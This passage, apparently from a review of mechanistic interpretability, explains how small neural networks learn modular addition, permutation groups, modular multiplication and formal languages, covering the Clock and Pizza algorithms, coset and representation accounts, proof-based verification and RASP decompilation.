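where $\lambda$ is the suitably scaled weight decay and $\Lambda$ measures how easily small weight changes alter the output along that wave. Waves that the network represents weakly have a small $\Lambda$, so they keep the largest share of error. In the theory, this error strengthens them, and the process continues long after the network has fitted the data.

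The growth is gradual, but accuracy can still jump. The network gets a test pair right once the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. If many pairs reach this point at about the same time, accuracy rises steeply without any abrupt change inside the network.

The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a large grid of simple networks and a smaller grid of one-block transformers. But as they point out, the same relation occurs in linear models whose features never change, so the timing alone doesn't confirm their mechanism. Fourier structure kept developing in the simple networks after training accuracy reached its maximum, which is more direct evidence. The theory also assumes without proof that the remaining error strengthens the useful waves.

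### Why training finds waves

An algorithm's efficiency does not explain how gradient descent finds it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the addition table. Adding $k$ to $a$ moves every answer $k$ steps around the circle, which changes a wave's phase but not its shape. When all the weights are small, the main part of the gradient is built from these shifts, so each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

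For one neuron, let $u_r$, $v_r$ and $z_r$ be the strengths of frequency $r$ in the weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer. If the phases already match, their equations reduce to

$$\dot u_r \approx C z_r v_r - \lambda u_r, \qquad \dot v_r \approx C z_r u_r - \lambda v_r, \qquad \dot z_r \approx C u_r v_r - \lambda z_r,$$

where the dot means the rate of change, $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks all three. A frequency that starts too weak dies out, and one that starts above a threshold grows faster and faster.

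Wang and colleagues tested the role of weight decay in two-layer networks by giving 10% of the training pairs random wrong answers. Without weight decay, the network memorized everything, including the wrong answers, and got none of the test pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it generalized almost perfectly but still remembered nearly all the wrong answers. At 0.0005, it learned the rule and forgot the wrong answers, and at 0.001, training failed. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were dominated by a single frequency.

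He et al. analyse which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. A neuron's random initial weights contain all frequencies, each with a starting strength and a misalignment $D$, the difference between its output phase and twice its input phase. A frequency's growth rate is proportional to $\cos D$ and rises with its strength, while $D$ shrinks towards zero, so a small early lead keeps growing. They call this a lottery, won by a frequency that starts strong and well aligned. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. The proof assumes small initial weights, training on the whole addition table, and neurons that square their inputs.

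This account explains why each neuron has one frequency, but not why Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses only five of the 56 possible frequencies. If frequencies competed separately within each neuron, the neurons together should cover many frequencies, and in He and colleagues' network they do cover all 11. One possible reason is that the transformer's neurons all read the same 128-number vectors, so frequencies may also compete for space in those vectors.

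Spreading neurons across more frequencies lowers the loss. He et al. built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. The training method also affects how many frequencies a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with ordinary backpropagation for $p = 31$ needed an average of 6.7 input frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

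### Revising the three phases

He and colleagues also trained their network on 75% of the table with weight decay. By the end of memorization, most neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Memorization and the Fourier algorithm are therefore less separate here than in the three-phase account, where the key frequencies play no part at first.

Test accuracy at that stage was already around 70%, which the network could reach without learning to add. Its design guarantees the same answer for $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$, and about 72% of the test pairs should have their mirror image in the training set. The network failed completely on the pairs that didn't.

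Generalization then had two stages. In the first, the dominant waves kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. The total size of the weights also rose, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it fell during both circuit formation and cleanup. In the second stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and the last errors slowly disappeared. So removing unneeded components is important in both networks, but shrinking weights don't reliably indicate that the algorithm is forming.

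Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, question another part of the picture, that hidden progress begins once the training loss is close to zero. The loss measures confidence as well as correctness, so a network can get every training pair right and still have a substantial loss. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the table for $p = 31$, and examined a period of 7,500 updates that they had chosen in advance. In every run:

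- all training answers stayed correct, and the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%;
- accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%;
- the share of the neurons' activity that depends only on $a + b$ rose from about 2% to nearly 12%.

At regular intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the neurons' activations, using only the training pairs. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500, while the network's own output layer did not reach it until update 9,600 or later. Part of the delay in these networks therefore comes from the output layer, which learns slowly to use features that already support the right answer.

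The result was different in a one-block transformer trained on 20% of the table for $p = 113$. A new output layer did worse than the network's own because it gave all 56 frequencies equal weight. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the new layer to the eight strongest frequencies, it generalized earlier than the network in all ten runs. But restricting the network's own scores to those eight frequencies helped about as much. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account of cleanup, since removing the memorized part by hand shows that the algorithm already works.

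In the same runs, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy improved on unseen pairs whose mirror images were also absent from the training set. The rise depended on an added setting that slowly reduced the size of the scores. With that size held fixed, the loss fell as the network generalized. All these experiments also used updates with a fixed step length, so the weights kept moving however small the gradient became. The experiments show that a network can learn the rule while its training loss stays flat or even rises, but they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. Transformers with a second block also generalized at first, but later began to get training pairs wrong, and six of the ten ended below 99% accuracy on unseen pairs.

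## Rival explanations of modular addition and other group operations

The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can carry out. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when attention cannot do this. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention weight, so its attention could only add the two number vectors. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the second combined them by a different procedure, which the researchers called the Pizza.

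### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza has four steps:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle at the angles $wa$ and $wb$, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points, which is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

3. Double the angle of the midpoint.
4. Score each candidate $c$ by how well its angle matches the result.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, depending on $a-b$, so step 3 has to ignore its sign. Absolute values do this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. ReLU neurons can easily produce them, since $|x|$ is the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The final score, or logit, is

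$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first weakens the signal when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre whatever their sum. For $p = 7$, the strength of the signal is:

| Difference between $a$ and $b$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
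| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

With only frequency 1, the signal falls to 22% of full strength when $a$ and $b$ differ by 3. The other two frequencies place the same numbers closer together, so a network can compensate by adding the scores.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network's number vectors, the network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

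Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. At a width of 1,024, eight times their usual width, they found a network that learned the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though only after several attempts.

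These comparisons cover a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed the test for circular number vectors, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the number vectors lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The test requires each of the four main directions in the number vectors to follow a single wave almost exactly, so it may also exclude networks that mix two waves in one direction.

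### How the neurons double the angle

Step 3 was still partly unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the neurons in the Clock network, and Zhong and colleagues had checked the neurons' output in the Pizza network by running every pair of inputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons turn their inputs into outputs in transformers with fixed attention.

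Each neuron mostly responds to one frequency and has an input phase $\phi$ and an output phase close to $2\phi$, the pattern that He and colleagues later analysed in a simpler network. Yip and colleagues noticed that the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

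The area under a curve can be estimated by adding up the areas of thin rectangles, and each neuron acts as one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and its weights determine the width. The factor that depends on $a-b$ is the same for every neuron at a given frequency, so it multiplies the whole sum.

This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without running the network on all pairs. From the phases and weights alone, Yip and colleagues proved that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error, measured on every input, was 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because the proof assumes the worst case for every rectangle, whereas many of the errors cancel. They still show that the explanation captures something about the weights, since a bound of 100% or more would be uninformative.

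The researchers trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks. The account therefore describes many of the networks well, but not all.

The outputs were more surprising. In the main network, the Clock formula fitted the final scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the attention was fixed. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second wave, at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

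$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which favours the right answer exactly where the Pizza's signal is weak. With $p = 7$ and frequency 1, adding 0.42 times this term changes the strengths for differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 to 0.58, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.60. The dependence on $a-b$ almost disappears, and the scores look like the Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had already found extra circles in their Pizza network that add a term of the same form, but those contributed little by the end of training, which they suspected was due to weight decay. Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay (0.01 instead of 2), which may be why the correction remained strong in their networks. In any case, the final scores are weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses.

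### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine its remainder after division by 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number.

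A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency can narrow the answer approximately. Modulo 7, the numbers at frequency 2 lie around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron that is active when the sum falls in the stretch 4, 1, 5 limits the answer to those three. If a neuron at frequency 1 limits it to 0, 1, 2, only 1 remains. McCracken and colleagues call such stretches approximate cosets. (An exact coset here is a set of evenly spaced numbers like those in the remainder theorem.)

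They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses $m$ random frequencies, each contributing a score of at most 1. For modulus $n$, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

The number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For $n = 113$, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4, and Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to eight. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

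Networks with one hidden layer and no separate number vectors use about $n/2$ frequencies. Adding trainable number vectors or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. This helps explain why He and colleagues' simple network used every frequency while Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the extra layer has this effect.

In most of the training settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with simple waves did not reduce accuracy. That is good evidence of a common structure, but the approximate cosets add less to it than their name suggests, because a wave is positive along one continuous stretch of its circle, so any ReLU neuron whose input is a wave is automatically active on an approximate coset. The results for modulus 66 are more informative. Networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, which let neurons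 pick out exact cosets. Even so, they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not align with exact cosets.

The common description also omits the difference that led Zhong and colleagues to distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Both fit the description, but only the pure Pizza gives a weak signal for opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues present the description as a high-level strategy that allows different implementations. It predicts the number of frequencies well, but the more detailed accounts are still needed to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong.

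*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) found that the Clock and Pizza accounts are closer than they had seemed. The researchers examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. Across all pairs, these inputs would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, but would fill a disc if it had only taken midpoints. The example Clock and Pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues both gave a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together.

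They conclude that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally. For this architecture, the result is strong evidence against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplication, but weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' original account, in which the ReLU neurons did part of it. The two released networks still behave differently when only a few circles remain. A correction like the one in Yip and colleagues' networks might explain this, since it makes a Pizza's scores resemble those of a Clock.

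The conclusion also does not hold for every architecture. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to add modulo 23, with a picture of a letter for each number. In the simplest version of the task, which uses one fixed picture per number, products of waves in $a$ and $b$ already dominate the input to the feedforward layer, so the activation function in that layer cannot have multiplied them. Attention can therefore do the Clock's multiplication in at least one kind of trained network.

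### Permutations, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of three objects form another group, with six elements. Here, 231 means that object 1 moves to position 2, object 2 to position 3 and object 3 to position 1. Applying 132 first and then 213 gives 231. The reverse order gives 312, so order matters, unlike in modular addition.

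A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle and has a 2×2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller ones. A matrix's character is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by a third of a turn.

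Cosets divide a group into equal parts. Among the permutations of three objects, the two that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining each of the two with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the two permutations that send object 1 to position 2. There are nine such sets, one for each pairing of object and position, and each permutation belongs to three of them.

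Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to combine group elements by multiplying representation matrices. To find the product $ab$, the network would look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and then score each candidate $c$ by the character of $abc^{-1}$, which is highest when $c = ab$. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, whose entries are built from the cosines and sines of the angles.

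Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test which cosets the answer belongs to, and each candidate's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the answer. If the right answer is 231, the two accounts give these scores:

| Candidate | Character | Shared cosets |
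|---|---|---|
| **231** | **2** | **3** |
| 213 | 0 | 1 |
| 132 | 0 | 1 |
| 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 123 | −1 | 0 |
| 312 | −1 | 0 |

The scores always differ by exactly 1. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the network's outputs alone cannot show which account is right.

### The evidence for each account

Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer trained on the 120 permutations of five objects. Two representations accounted for almost all of its input weights. One was the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle representation, and the other recorded only whether a permutation is even or odd. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.

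They could also reconstruct the four-dimensional matrix $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly from the neuron activations. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and the account did not specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues describe the neurons' work more concretely. Suppose a neuron tests whether $ab$ sends object 1 to position 2. Let $m$ be the position to which $b$ sends object 1, and let $m'$ be the position from which $a$ moves an object to position 2. The answer is yes exactly when $m = m'$. The network assigns a different number $v$ to each position, and the neuron receives

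$$v(m') - v(m).$$

The neuron's input is zero if $ab$ sends 1 to 2. If the input is positive, the neuron activates and lowers the scores of candidates that send 1 to 2. A second neuron with the opposite signs covers negative inputs. For five objects, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. They found that more than 99% of neurons had inputs that depended to some degree on cosets. Most had nearly constant inputs within each coset, although many used subgroups other than those described here. Removing the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

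Stander and colleagues then changed the five-object networks in ways that should break or preserve the tests. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative differences, cut the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

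The reconstructed matrices are compatible with both accounts, so they don't favour that of Chughtai and colleagues. A permutation can be written as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever it sends a given object to a given position, so each entry shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. For three objects, each entry of the triangle matrix is a weighted sum of the grid's entries, and the same holds for the four-dimensional representation with five objects. A network that computes coset membership therefore contains the information needed to reconstruct $\rho(ab)$, even if it never multiplies two matrices.

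### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. Their explanation uses what they call ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that a representation only rearranges, such as the corners of the triangle.

The numbers $v$ then measure how far each corner lies along a chosen direction in the plane. The neuron's input depends on the representation, because the matrices move the corners. It is also constant on cosets, because it depends only on which corner ends up where. Wu and colleagues prove that any function that depends on a single representation and is constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set.

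In their account, a circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and all its neurons use the same direction. Each candidate's score then depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so if the circuit gives the right answer for one pair of inputs, it does so for every pair. The scores need not follow the simple pattern in the table, since two candidates with the same character can score differently. This may explain some of the variance that the characters did not.

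The sizes of the ρ-sets also explain Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest ρ-set of the more common representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the trained network:

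1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Running the network on every pair gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should give a bound close to that figure with less computation. These are the results for 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects:

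| Method | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| cosets alone | 0% | – |

The average for ρ-sets combines very different results. The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the neurons did not share a common direction, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average bound was 91.7%. The proofs therefore showed that the explanation works very well for about half the networks but is incomplete for the others.

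The 0% for cosets doesn't show that Stander and colleagues were wrong about the neurons. Their description leaves the numbers $v$ and much of the output weights unspecified, so the proof must assume the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the description into a proof.

Later work criticized the earlier interventions because they had effects in the same direction when repeated on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold. An intervention can rule out an explanation whose prediction fails, but a successful prediction is weaker evidence when other mechanisms would produce the same effect. With the proof method, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof may only mean that a better proof was possible.

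### Multiplication in the right order

Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained on multiplication modulo a prime use all frequencies, instead of the few used for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that this apparent lack of simple structure came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

Repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 7 produces every number from 1 to 6:

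| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 6 modulo 7, one can write both as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 4 and 3. The sum is 7, or 1 modulo 6, so the answer is $3^1 = 3$, which equals 24 modulo 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication modulo $p$ into addition modulo $p-1$. A network could therefore multiply using the same waves as for addition, but they would look irregular if the numbers were listed in their usual order.

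Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113, with the same settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The number vectors had no dominant frequencies in the usual order, but reordering the numbers by exponent revealed four. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when strength is spread evenly over the frequencies and close to 1 when it is concentrated in one, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. After the reordering, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none before.

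At frequency 56, one of the four frequencies, the wave alternates between +1 and −1 as the exponent increases, so it only shows whether the exponent is even or odd. The numbers with even exponents are the perfect squares modulo 113, and they form an exact subgroup. This wave therefore plays the same role as the even/odd representation of permutations.

The pattern also appeared with nine smaller primes, and in about 80% of the runs with different random starting weights for $p = 113$. Nguyen concludes that the network applies the Clock to the exponents. The measurements make it very likely that the network uses waves in the exponents, but both the Clock and the Pizza start from such waves. Nguyen reports no interventions that would distinguish the two, and does not explain why the pattern was missing from the remaining 20% of runs.

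## Formal languages and processes with hidden states

Modular addition and the other group tasks only combine two elements. Other tasks, such as tracking the flips in Othello, need a long chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Formal languages need the same kind of chain but have much simpler rules.

### Automata and brackets

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings. One example is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

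A finite automaton, like the corridor and the street map described earlier, can test whether a string belongs to this language. If the automaton's state after $t-1$ symbols is $q_{t-1}$ and the next symbol is $\sigma_t$, its new state is

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed table. The automaton for the example, known as parity, has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. A string belongs to the language if the automaton ends in "even". Languages that a finite automaton can recognize in this way are called regular.

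The Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. With round and curly brackets, "{()}" is valid but "({)}" is not. A string can be checked with a stack, by adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack. Without a limit on depth, the stack can grow without bound, so no finite automaton can recognize the language. With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4, only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 stacks are possible, and a finite automaton can have one state for each.

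### Shortcuts through many steps

A small transformer has too few layers to follow an automaton through 100 symbols one step at a time, just as Othello-GPT has too few to replay a game move by move. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can instead combine the effects of many symbols in parallel. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, which for parity is either "switch" or "stay". Two neighbouring functions combine into one function for both symbols, two of those combine into one for four symbols, and so on. A string of 100 symbols needs seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

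Parity needs only one layer. Attention adds up the 1s, and the feedforward part of the layer works out whether the total is odd:

| String so far | State, updated step by step | Number of 1s | Remainder after dividing by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | odd | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | even | 2 | 0 |
| 1011 | odd | 3 | 1 |

The two methods always agree, but the second relies on a number, the count of 1s, that the automaton never uses.

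Many other automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the string because, by the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, they can be built from counters like this one and simple memory units. The exceptions involve groups such as the permutations of five objects, to which the limit on fixed-depth transformers described earlier applies. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that a transformer can handle every regular language if it repeats some of its layers more often for longer inputs. They prove that about $\log N$ repetitions also suffice for context-free languages, which include brackets nested to any depth, but their general construction adds around $N^6$ blank symbols to an input of length $N$.

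Liu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata. Given a string of 100 symbols, a transformer had to output the automaton's state after each symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they cannot have memorized the answers. However, training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

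Liu and colleagues did not work out the mechanism of most of these networks. In a task that tracks a walker in a corridor, where a blocked step leaves the walker in place, some attention heads picked out the walker's latest visits to either end, as in a solution the researchers had built by hand. For parity, the errors suggest that the network first counts the 1s, which means its feedforward layers have to learn from examples which counts are odd. Half the symbols in the training strings were 1s, so only about one string in a thousand had more than 65 of them. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, and the errors were concentrated at unusual counts. Unusual counts should not cause such errors in a network that tracks only whether the count so far is even or odd.

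The transformers also did much worse on strings longer than those in training, for both parity and brackets. This was only partly due to untrained position vectors, which also complicated the results on long chess games. When the researchers shifted the positions at random during training so that the network saw all of them, accuracy on long strings improved but was still imperfect. An LSTM made no errors, and neither did transformers trained to write out every intermediate state, with attention biased towards recent symbols.

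With suitable weights, the shortcuts would be exact at any length they were built for. Their weakness is that they introduce extra quantities, such as the count, whose values the training data may not fully cover.

### Many solutions to one bracket task

The obvious way for a transformer to match brackets is to imitate a stack by attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how typical such heads are. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. All the networks predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

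Wen and colleagues' theory explains why. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and let $u$ be the vector that a bracket contributes to the second layer's attention output. For a network to predict perfectly at every length, each matching pair must cancel out:

$$u(\text{opening}) + u(\text{closing}) = 0.$$

Inserting copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string doesn't change which bracket may come next. But if the two brackets' contributions didn't cancel, the remainder would grow with each copy until it outweighed the contribution of the unmatched bracket that determines the answer.

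Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every bracket the same weight. In the string "({}(", the two curly brackets cancel, leaving round brackets at depths 1 and 2, so only ")" can close the deeper one. Networks with attention fixed at equal weights were more than 99% accurate. Their attention patterns don't reflect the nesting, although the networks as a whole handle it well.

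Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on one string to measure how much the results of ordinary training vary. The average squared difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers replaced the first layer with fixed labels for type and depth, so much of the variation may come from differences in the first layer's output.

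Different attention patterns need not mean different algorithms, since these networks may all cancel matched pairs, each in its own way. The cancellation condition also helps predict which networks will fail. Among networks with fixed labels, those that violated the condition more were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Penalizing networks during training for changing their output when matched brackets were added to the front of a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy.

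Single weight matrices can mislead too. Wen and colleagues proved that setting the right weights to zero in a large random transformer almost certainly leaves a close copy of any given smaller one. Many of the large network's layers then only pass on their input. Any one matrix can belong to such a layer, so two networks that compute entirely different functions can share it. A matrix therefore need not reveal what its network does, though the proof doesn't show that matrices in trained networks are usually uninformative. In modular addition, the output weights were a good clue, which Nanda and colleagues then checked against activations and ablations. Wen and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to such work, which examines a whole circuit.

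Attention patterns can still suggest ideas worth checking. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. Each symmetry is a sequence of reflections, written as a word using an alphabet of three letters, and different words can describe the same symmetry. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict which letters can begin or end a shortest word for a given symmetry. Attention concentrated at the start of the word for first letters and on alternate positions for last letters.

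These patterns led them to two mathematical statements, which they proved without using the network. One is that the first six letters of a word in standard form (the alphabetically first of the shortest words) always determine which letters can come first. The other is that the second-to-last letter can also come last exactly when some letter recurs two places later, counting only every other position back from the end.

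The proofs are about the group and do not explain how the network works. Grigsby and colleagues leave the extraction of a circuit to future work. In their closest test, they hid everything after the first five letters, and the network still predicted first letters with high accuracy. This confirms where the useful information is but does not show how the network uses it. The network was also perfect on words it had not seen in training, but those words all had more than 26 letters, and the first six are enough to determine the answer.

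### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Since single components can mislead, a good explanation should cover the whole network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method that turns a trained transformer into a short program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. (Tracr, a tool covered in the next section, translates in the opposite direction.) Huang and colleagues' version has four operations:

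- **Select** gives every pair of positions a score, as attention does.
- **Aggregate** uses these scores to take a weighted average over the current and earlier positions.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function at each position separately, like a feedforward layer.
- **Project** turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The first stage rewrites the whole network in this language. The residual stream is a sum, so the method can give each path through the network its own variable. In the first layer, for example, an attention head reads a token vector plus a position vector. When the head compares two such sums, the result splits into four comparisons (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each becomes a line of the program.

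The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales each vector according to how much its entries vary. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, if at all.

The resulting program can be too long to read. A network with one layer and one head gives 13 lines. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads gives 16,201,616.

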